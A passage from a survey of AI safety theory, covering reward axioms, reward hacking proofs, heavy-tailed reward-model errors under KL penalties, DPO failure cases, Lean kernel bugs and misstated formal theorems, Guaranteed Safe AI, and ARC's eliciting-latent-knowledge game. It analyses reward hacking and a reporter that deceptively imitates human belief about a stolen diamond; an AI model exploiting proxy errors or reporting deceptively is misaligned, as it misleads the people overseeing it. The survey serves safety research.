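- **Completeness:** any two options are comparable, though they may be equally good.
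- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

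The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee that a single number can measure how good each history is. The agent could always receive the change in that number as its reward, but calculating the change might require the whole history. The fifth axiom removes this need and allows the discount factor, usually a fixed γ, to vary from step to step.

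The task with two alternating states violates the fifth axiom. The agent should prefer action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken a later preference but cannot reverse it, because the factor is never negative.

Limits on expected cost can violate independence, which matters more for safety. In the budget example, the risky action gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, and the safe action gives 1 at no cost. If the average cost may not exceed 1/2, the safe action is better because the risky one breaks the limit. Mixing each action 50-50 with an option that has no reward or cost reverses the preference, because the risky mixture earns 5 on average and just meets the limit, while the safe mixture earns 0.5. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another in which a limit violates continuity.

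A designer can respond by keeping the limit separate from the reward, as constrained MDPs do. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. A designer who insists on one reward must accept the axioms as a substantive view about goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this view rules out goals whose values people cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

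### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Even if a correct reward exists, designers usually have only an approximation, or proxy. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of rewards as hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, changing a policy to increase the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward.

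Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the reward for each room in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Plans in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | attic; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic and bedroom; kitchen |

In the second row, cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. A proxy can safely leave out part of the true reward only if that part never outweighs the part it includes.

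The safe rows are safe only if the robot cannot randomise between plans. With the proxy in the first row, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.5 on average by both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. The first robot does better by the proxy but worse by the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

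Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite MDP, if all stationary policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Unless two non-constant linear functions rise in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and randomised policies make every small change possible. Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

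Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because these sets still allow small changes in every direction. However, useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies.

The theorem shows that an unqualified guarantee can cover very little, but not how often reward hacking occurs. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a misranked pair of policies even if training would never encounter it. For example, the proxy reward for a robot learning to wash dishes would undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but the robot is unlikely to discover that policy. They recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

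*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding standard, under which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than a base policy. Developers of language models already have a natural base policy, the model they start from.

### Training with a KL penalty

RLHF, the training from human feedback on which Safe RLHF builds, begins with a reward model that learns from comparisons to give each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

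σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

A difference of 1.1 in the scores corresponds to a preference of 75 per cent. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets out, training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other). The developer then trains the language model, often with PPO or GRPO, to maximise

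average score − β × KL(model, reference model).

The reference model is usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

Researchers hope that a model kept close to the reference by the penalty will keep producing the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Experiments that Leo Gao and colleagues published in 2023 provide some evidence for this, since true quality fell once the KL divergence had grown too large. If the reward model's errors are bounded, the KL divergence also limits how much the average error can change. A KL of 0.02 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) can shift at most 10 per cent of the probability, so it can change the average error by at most a tenth of the range of possible errors.

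If errors have no useful bound, that argument gives no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the outcome then depends on how rare the extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reward model's error on answers from the reference model exceeds *R* with probability *R*^(−2), for *R* of 1 or more. Errors above a million then occur on average once in 10¹² answers.

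Now change the model so that it gives such answers with probability 0.001, and leave the relative probabilities of all other answers as they were. These answers add at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence has one term for the answers that became more likely and one for the rest:

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The extreme answers become a billion times more likely, but the penalty depends on the logarithm of that factor and applies to only a thousandth of the answers. The policy can do even better with rarer errors. Moving a probability of 0.00001 to errors above a billion adds at least 10,000 to the reward and only about 0.0003 nats to the penalty.

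Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy whose KL from the reference model is close to zero has almost the same average quality as that model, even when its proxy reward is enormous.

Suppose instead that the error has a light tail, exceeding *R* with probability e^(−*R*). Moving 0.001 of the probability to errors above a million again adds about 1,000 to the reward, but it now takes about 1,000 nats. Under a limit of 0.02 nats, no policy can raise the average error by more than about 0.21.

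A second theorem gives a positive result for light tails. If errors are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is essential. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for answers whose quality is below −1 or above 1, and for those in between it has a random error that averages zero. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality. But nearly all answers with extremely high proxy scores are ordinary ones with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores does not keep raising quality. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0, but with their distributions it is 1. Either way it stays bounded.)

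The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow during training, which could still improve true quality. They are more worried about developers who cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target. Under a fixed cap, a model may gain more reward by making rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. Bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe but can introduce another error. For example, a trading program with a bounded reward receives no extra penalty for losses beyond the bound.

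### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

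Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also used an optimiser to search for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas in the heavy-tailed example a small divergence is enough for a large gain in reward.

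The measurements suggest that these reward models did not have the problem, but the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores do not strictly imply light-tailed errors. The measurements also do not explain Gao's results, since quality should not fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

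The belief that a small KL divergence keeps a model safe is an unproved extension of the theory. It holds when the reward model's errors have a modest bound, but fails for some unbounded errors. A developer who relies on it therefore needs evidence about those errors as well as a measurement of the KL divergence.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. The paper's central theorem is that DPO optimises the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF.

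The derivation starts from the policy that maximises the objective exactly. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, for a prompt *x* and an answer *y* it is

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where π_ref is the reference model and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

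*Z*(*x*) would be very hard to calculate because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. DPO puts the remaining expression into the reward model's loss and minimises that loss by changing the language model's probabilities. According to the survey, this makes training much simpler and more stable.

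Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, and people prefer the first 75 per cent of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The optimal policy's odds of giving the first answer are 3 to the power 1/β, so it gives that answer 75 per cent of the time if β is 1, 90 per cent if β is 0.5 and 99.998 per cent if β is 0.1. A larger penalty weight β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

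### Where the equivalence stops helping

The KL penalty loses its effect when the recorded preference is unanimous. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 90 per cent of the time. The chance that ten comparisons all favour it is 35 per cent. No finite difference in reward fits a preference of 100 per cent, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds of the first answer rise, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, the right policy for the true preference would give the second answer 10 per cent of the time, but DPO pushes its probability towards zero. Fitting a reward model to the same ten comparisons without restraint would drive its scores apart in the same way. Stopping the fit early or penalising large scores would keep the difference finite, so the KL penalty could still affect the policy.

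In 2023 Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a repair. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that has a finite target: the policy's log-odds for the preferred answer should exceed the reference model's by 1/(2β). In the unanimous example with β = 1, the policy stops at odds of about 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 62 per cent. The penalty again limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but the method no longer optimises the objective in the original theorem.

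Poor coverage of the possible answers causes a different failure. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and people have compared only A and B. They prefer A 75 per cent of the time, and β is 1. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, so these two policies fit the data equally well:

| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
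| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.12 nats |
| Second policy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.05 nats |

The second policy nearly always gives an answer nobody has judged, and the loss does not reflect its larger KL divergence. The equivalence assumes that the comparisons determine the relative reward of every answer the reference model might give. Here they do not, so DPO's result depends on where training starts and how the network generalises.

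RLHF has no information about the value of C either, but it measures the KL on answers that the model itself produces, so it penalizes moving towards C. The second policy would be optimal only if the reward model scored C about 5 points above A. One remedy for DPO is to sample new answers during training and apply a KL penalty to them as well, which makes the method less simple. Another is to collect comparisons that include answers like C, which, unlike a penalty, also shows whether C is any good.

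## Machine-checked proofs and machine-found counterexamples, 2019 to 2026

The false theorem about CVaR survived for eight years because readers did not notice that a maximum and a minimum were in the wrong order. A proof assistant is a program that catches such mistakes. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Lean and Coq are widely used proof assistants.

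A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It does not establish that the formal statement means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* of at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is different from *c*ⁿ. This looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the sentence as a well-formed statement even though it is false. (It would reject any attempted proof.)

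A proof assistant's kernel also cannot check whether a real system meets a theorem's assumptions, which is a problem for anyone who wants proofs about deployed AI. A valid Lean proof of the stability theorems for adaptive control in 1980 would not have kept Rohrs's plant stable, because the plant did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Formal proofs in reinforcement learning

In 2021, Koundinya Vajjha and colleagues published CertRL, a Coq proof that value iteration and policy iteration converge. Both methods use known transition probabilities, so the proof did not have to deal with random data. The same group's *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) moved towards learning from experience by proving in Coq a 1950s theorem about noisy updates. That theorem can help prove that an older version of Q-learning converges, but it does not cover TD learning with linear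 function approximation.

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) used Lean to prove that tabular Q-learning and on-policy linear TD learning converge with probability 1 on data from a single long run. Zhang's reasons for doing so included the off-policy actor-critic error of 2012, a "pseudoproof" in a published paper on average rewards, and a major gap in the first edition of a standard textbook.

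The formal theorems make these assumptions explicit:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The process can get from any state to any other and is not locked into a fixed cycle. For Q-learning, this must hold for pairs of states and actions.
- For linear TD learning, no feature is a weighted sum of the others.
- The step size at time *t* is 1/(*t* + 2)^ν, where ν lies strictly between 2/3 and 1.
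- One fixed policy generates all the data.

With ν = 0.75, the step size starts at 0.59 and falls to 0.001 after 10,000 steps. The limits on ν come from the method of proof, and Zhang expects ν = 1 to be easy to add. But many programs use a constant step size, Q-learning with actions chosen from the program's own changing estimates, or both, and the theorems cover neither. Lean also requires users to prove every assumption of a theorem before applying it. The assumption about the features cannot be proved for Baird's example, so anyone trying to apply the theorem there in Lean would have immediately found the mismatch that Yao found.

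Formal proofs can take a lot of work. One formula for an expected value, which a person would write without explanation, took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Zhang began with no knowledge of Lean and finished in three months of part-time work with help from language models. In November 2025, Zhang judged that the models could not have done the project alone. That judgement was soon out of date, because within a year Anthropic had generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

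### When the proof and the program use different step sizes

Older convergence proofs for Q-learning usually use a local clock, meaning that the step size depends on how often the learner has visited the current state. Most programs use a global clock, where the step size depends only on the total number of steps. Convergence proofs exist for both clocks when rewards are discounted and the learned values are stored in a table.

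Differential TD learning, a method for long-run average rewards, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. A setting η controls how fast that estimate moves compared with the value estimates. Yi Wan and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 in a paper that used a global clock in the main text but a local clock in the appendix proof. A later proof covered the global clock only for sufficiently small η.

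Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, showed that the algorithm can fail in the remaining cases. Their smallest example has 25 states (a normal state, 23 rare failure states and a recovery state), and all rewards are 0. Under the policy being evaluated, the process leaves the normal state about once in 526 steps, then passes through one failure state and the recovery state before returning. The policy that collects the data spends 95.6 per cent of its time in the normal state and 1/550 in each of the others.

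With a global clock, the estimates for the rare states move more than 500 times slower than the estimate for the normal state. When η = *t*/550, the average motion of the estimates is stable only if (*t* + 3)(3*t* + 3) > 24*t*.

| *t* | (*t* + 3)(3*t* + 3) | 24*t* | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.75 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | 45 | 48 | no |
| 4 | 105 | 96 | yes |

With a global clock, the system is unstable for *t* between 1 and 3 and stable again above 3, so an engineer who tested a few settings could easily miss the problem. In simulations at *t* = 2, the estimates diverged. The proof covers only the average motion, so it is still not known whether they diverge with probability 1. With a local clock, the system is stable for every positive η.

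The 2021 proof was applied to a global clock without a proof that it extends to that case. Lean would have exposed the mismatch, because it does not accept a proof about one algorithm as a proof about another.

### An assumption lost in retelling

Neuroscientists use actor-critic learning to model how the brain works out which past actions earned a reward. They cite convergence theorems from mathematics but rarely check that the theorems hold in the form they use. In *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* (2026), Yang showed that one widely cited theorem is false in its commonly retold form, which omits a boundedness assumption. Without that assumption, learning can diverge.

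Convergence proofs for such methods often compare the learner's jumps with a smooth motion, and assume that the weights stay bounded. A simpler process shows why this assumption matters. Suppose update number *n* subtracts *x*³/*n* from a single number *x*. The smooth motion leads to 0 from every starting point. The updates also approach 0 from *x* = 0.5, but from *x* = 3 they give −24, then 6,888, then about −109 billion. The step sizes shrink as the theory requires, but *x*³ grows much faster. A designer can enforce a bound by projection, as in robust adaptive control.

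Yang's corrected statement passes Lean's checks. Of the formal results, 12 have complete proofs, and two rest on listed axioms about noisy updates. A companion library proves those axioms. Three more results are counterexamples that refute the retold form. Yang used Kairos, a multi-agent AI system that checks scientific claims using formal proofs, randomised tests and simulations. Since the refutation concerns the retold form, the case is closer to an unproved extension than to a false theorem.

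### Cheaper counterexamples

A model can also learn to find counterexamples by practising on theorems with missing assumptions. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one assumption at a time from about 322,000 proved theorems. For example, the theorem that no even number above 2 is prime becomes false without "above 2". The model then has to propose 2 as a counterexample and prove in Lean that it is even and prime. Any counterexample must violate the missing assumption, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The model therefore earns a partial reward for proving that 2 is not above 2, even if it fails to prove the rest.

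This produced about 575,000 practice problems, though not all of them have a solution, since some of the removed assumptions may have been unnecessary. On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained system solved 222 on the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best of the other models. These were small models, and those used for comparison dated from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a reader found an error in the researchers' formulation of what counts as a counterexample.

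False statements also turn up in tests of AI provers. Yang's *Formal-AVS* collects 60 Lean statements about confidence sequences, statistical intervals that remain valid no matter when the user stops collecting data. Three were false as written. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, exposed all three and proved 53 of the remaining 57, while the other six solvers accepted the false statements.

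The best-known AI refutations of 2026 are in pure mathematics. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. A square grid, for example, has about 2*n* such pairs. OpenAI disproved the conjecture in May. Hulick (2026) reported in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result was correct but challenged mathematicians' norms for checking proofs and crediting ideas.

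In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had stated in its general form in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move points by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. Under the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. According to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*, Alpöge's three-dimensional map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends several points to the same place, so no map can undo it. The two-dimensional case was still open at the time.

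Several well-known mathematicians had published proofs of the conjecture that contained subtle errors. The counterexample is 216 characters long, and a mathematician can check it by hand. But Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, thought mathematicians could learn almost nothing from it about why the conjecture fails, whereas they could build on the May result. Alpöge was more hopeful and saw signs of a positive theorem behind the example.

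Blumberg's objection matters for theories that engineers rely on, because a bare counterexample may not reveal which hidden assumption failed. Lemma-incorporation, the repair that Lakatos's teacher preferred, requires knowing which one did. In reinforcement learning, Antrobius and Zhang first tried random search and found no counterexample. They then derived a general condition for stability and used it to build one by hand, so they also learned exactly which settings are safe. Once such a condition is known, checking a candidate takes only arithmetic, so this kind of problem should suit an AI search.

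### Bugs in the kernel

A faulty kernel can accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug.

Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check certain parameters in complicated definitions. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report. The mistake was in the program, not in the logical theory behind it, and a user could trigger it only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary checks.

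The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that another programmer had written in a different language. The proof exploited both the bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda's week-old version. Earlier that month, according to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found another bug in the official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the Collatz bug, that one did not affect the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

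Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argued that independent checkers offer little protection, and said he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence that they do help. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found.

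By October 2026, Lean came with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a machine-checked proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine con-leche, so the developers also provide a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

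### Errors in the statement

Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the formal statement is wrong. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstatement replaces an exact equation with a subtraction of natural numbers, and Lean turns any such result below zero into zero. Because 6 − 20 = 0 in Lean, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, and likewise for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof of the misstated conjecture.

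Mismatches also occur without intent to deceive. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

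*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the published output of three AI provers. All 635 proofs from two of them passed the kernel check, but an automatic comparison suggested that about 15 per cent of one prover's formal statements on a standard test did not match the original problems. The comparison is only a rough measure, although experts had found a similar rate. The third prover's "released proofs" contained only the test questions, with a placeholder for each proof.

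A formal proof can also differ from the written one even when the formal statement is faithful. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a difference in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. If the Lean statement is faithful, the theorem is still true, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. People would read that argument to understand the result or extend it to a new case.

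The obvious safeguard is to read the formal statement, but this can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Zhang's theorems are much shorter, but reading them also requires some knowledge of Lean's library. For example, the library's IsMarkovKernel condition requires only that the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, and has nothing to do with the Markov property.

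## Competing proposals for relying on safety guarantees

Even a correctly stated and proved theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets its assumptions, and researchers disagree about how best to show that it does. Some would build AI systems around proofs and put the assumptions into an explicit model. Others would search for counterexamples before building anything, weigh theorems alongside other evidence, or rely mainly on tests.

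### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
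- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's components, other road users and the weather, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a simpler backup system takes over under a less demanding specification.

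The best argument for the proposal is that a proof covers every case in the model, including those no tester thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author of the proposal, said in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is.

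The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so it does not have to analyse the neural network, which may have billions of parameters.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Raising it to 99 per cent for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. One way to reduce the problem is to approve the system for a short period and verify it again before the next.

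### Is the world model the weak point?

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, makes the main objection, which is that a developer with a proof still has to convince people that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather developers spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

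*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the limits of formal verification with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

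Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter replied that advocates had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That answers the objection for a fixed list of known pathogens. But the specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' own example is broader, covering any sequence that someone could use to make a substance harmful to health.

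Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

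The third reply is the strongest. The second shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside a network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. They suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and checking the system against all of them. As with the uncertainty sets of robust MDPs, a large set can make the system too cautious to be useful.

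People may not have time to write such models by hand, so AI systems would probably write many of them. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Of 135 results, 134 passed a check for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the structure of the reference model exactly. The most common error was adding structure that the reference lacked. The test probably understates what current systems can do, because the language models ran with reasoning switched off and the comparison could penalise harmless choices such as splitting one state into two. It still shows that passing a consistency check is poor evidence that a model is faithful.

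The same problem affects specifications. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 logic problems and found valid proofs that started from unfaithful translations of the question.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple designed it in early 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

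ARIA has since cancelled a strand of the programme that would have trained specialised models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the strand to software tools for modelling and proof.

Nora Ammann then took over as director. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and is spending £22 million on eight projects to verify software and hardware. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting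 code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. Even so, the new focus makes the world-model problem smaller, because software is already a formal object and its behaviour depends much less on unknown facts about people or biology. There is also a precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

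Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. That is close to the critics' view of where the risk lies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It says verification cannot remove every risk but predicts that it will secure many vulnerable components.

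### Searching for counterexamples before building

Paul Christiano, who helped develop debate, described a different approach in *My research methodology*. He alternates between proposing a plausible way to align an AI system and looking for a plausible story about how that method could fail. If he finds such a story, he rejects or changes the method before anyone builds it.

This approach has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing what future AI will look like. A method meant to work in every case must also work in simple, extreme ones, which people can analyse now. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and expected even a failed search to reveal simple cases that make alignment hard.

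The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, turned the approach into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker" in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI system called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that it still appears to be there. The predictor may internally represent that the diamond is gone, but its forecast includes only what the cameras will show.

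The builder first proposes training a second system, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People label the training examples by looking at the camera pictures. The breaker replies that training could produce either a reporter that gives the information in the predictor's internal state or one that works out what a person would believe.

| Situation | Person's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Reporter that reports what the predictor knows | Reporter that imitates a person |
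|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, cameras working | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen, cameras working | no | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, cameras show a false picture | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters get every answer right, and training may produce whichever is simpler. If the data also include human-labelled examples of the third, training penalises the honest reporter.

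The builder can try to rule out imitation by rewarding answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the breaker's counterexample. Suppose a person looking at a picture would think there is a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is present. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "yes" nine times out of ten. Its answers then depend on the internal state but contain no information about the diamond beyond what the picture shows, so it will usually answer "yes" even if a thief has taken the diamond.

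The main objection to this approach is that it may rule out methods that would work. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC acknowledged that situations like its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". A researcher who took this approach in 1995 would have rejected off-policy Q-learning with neural networks because of Baird's counterexample, but DQN succeeded with that combination twenty years later.

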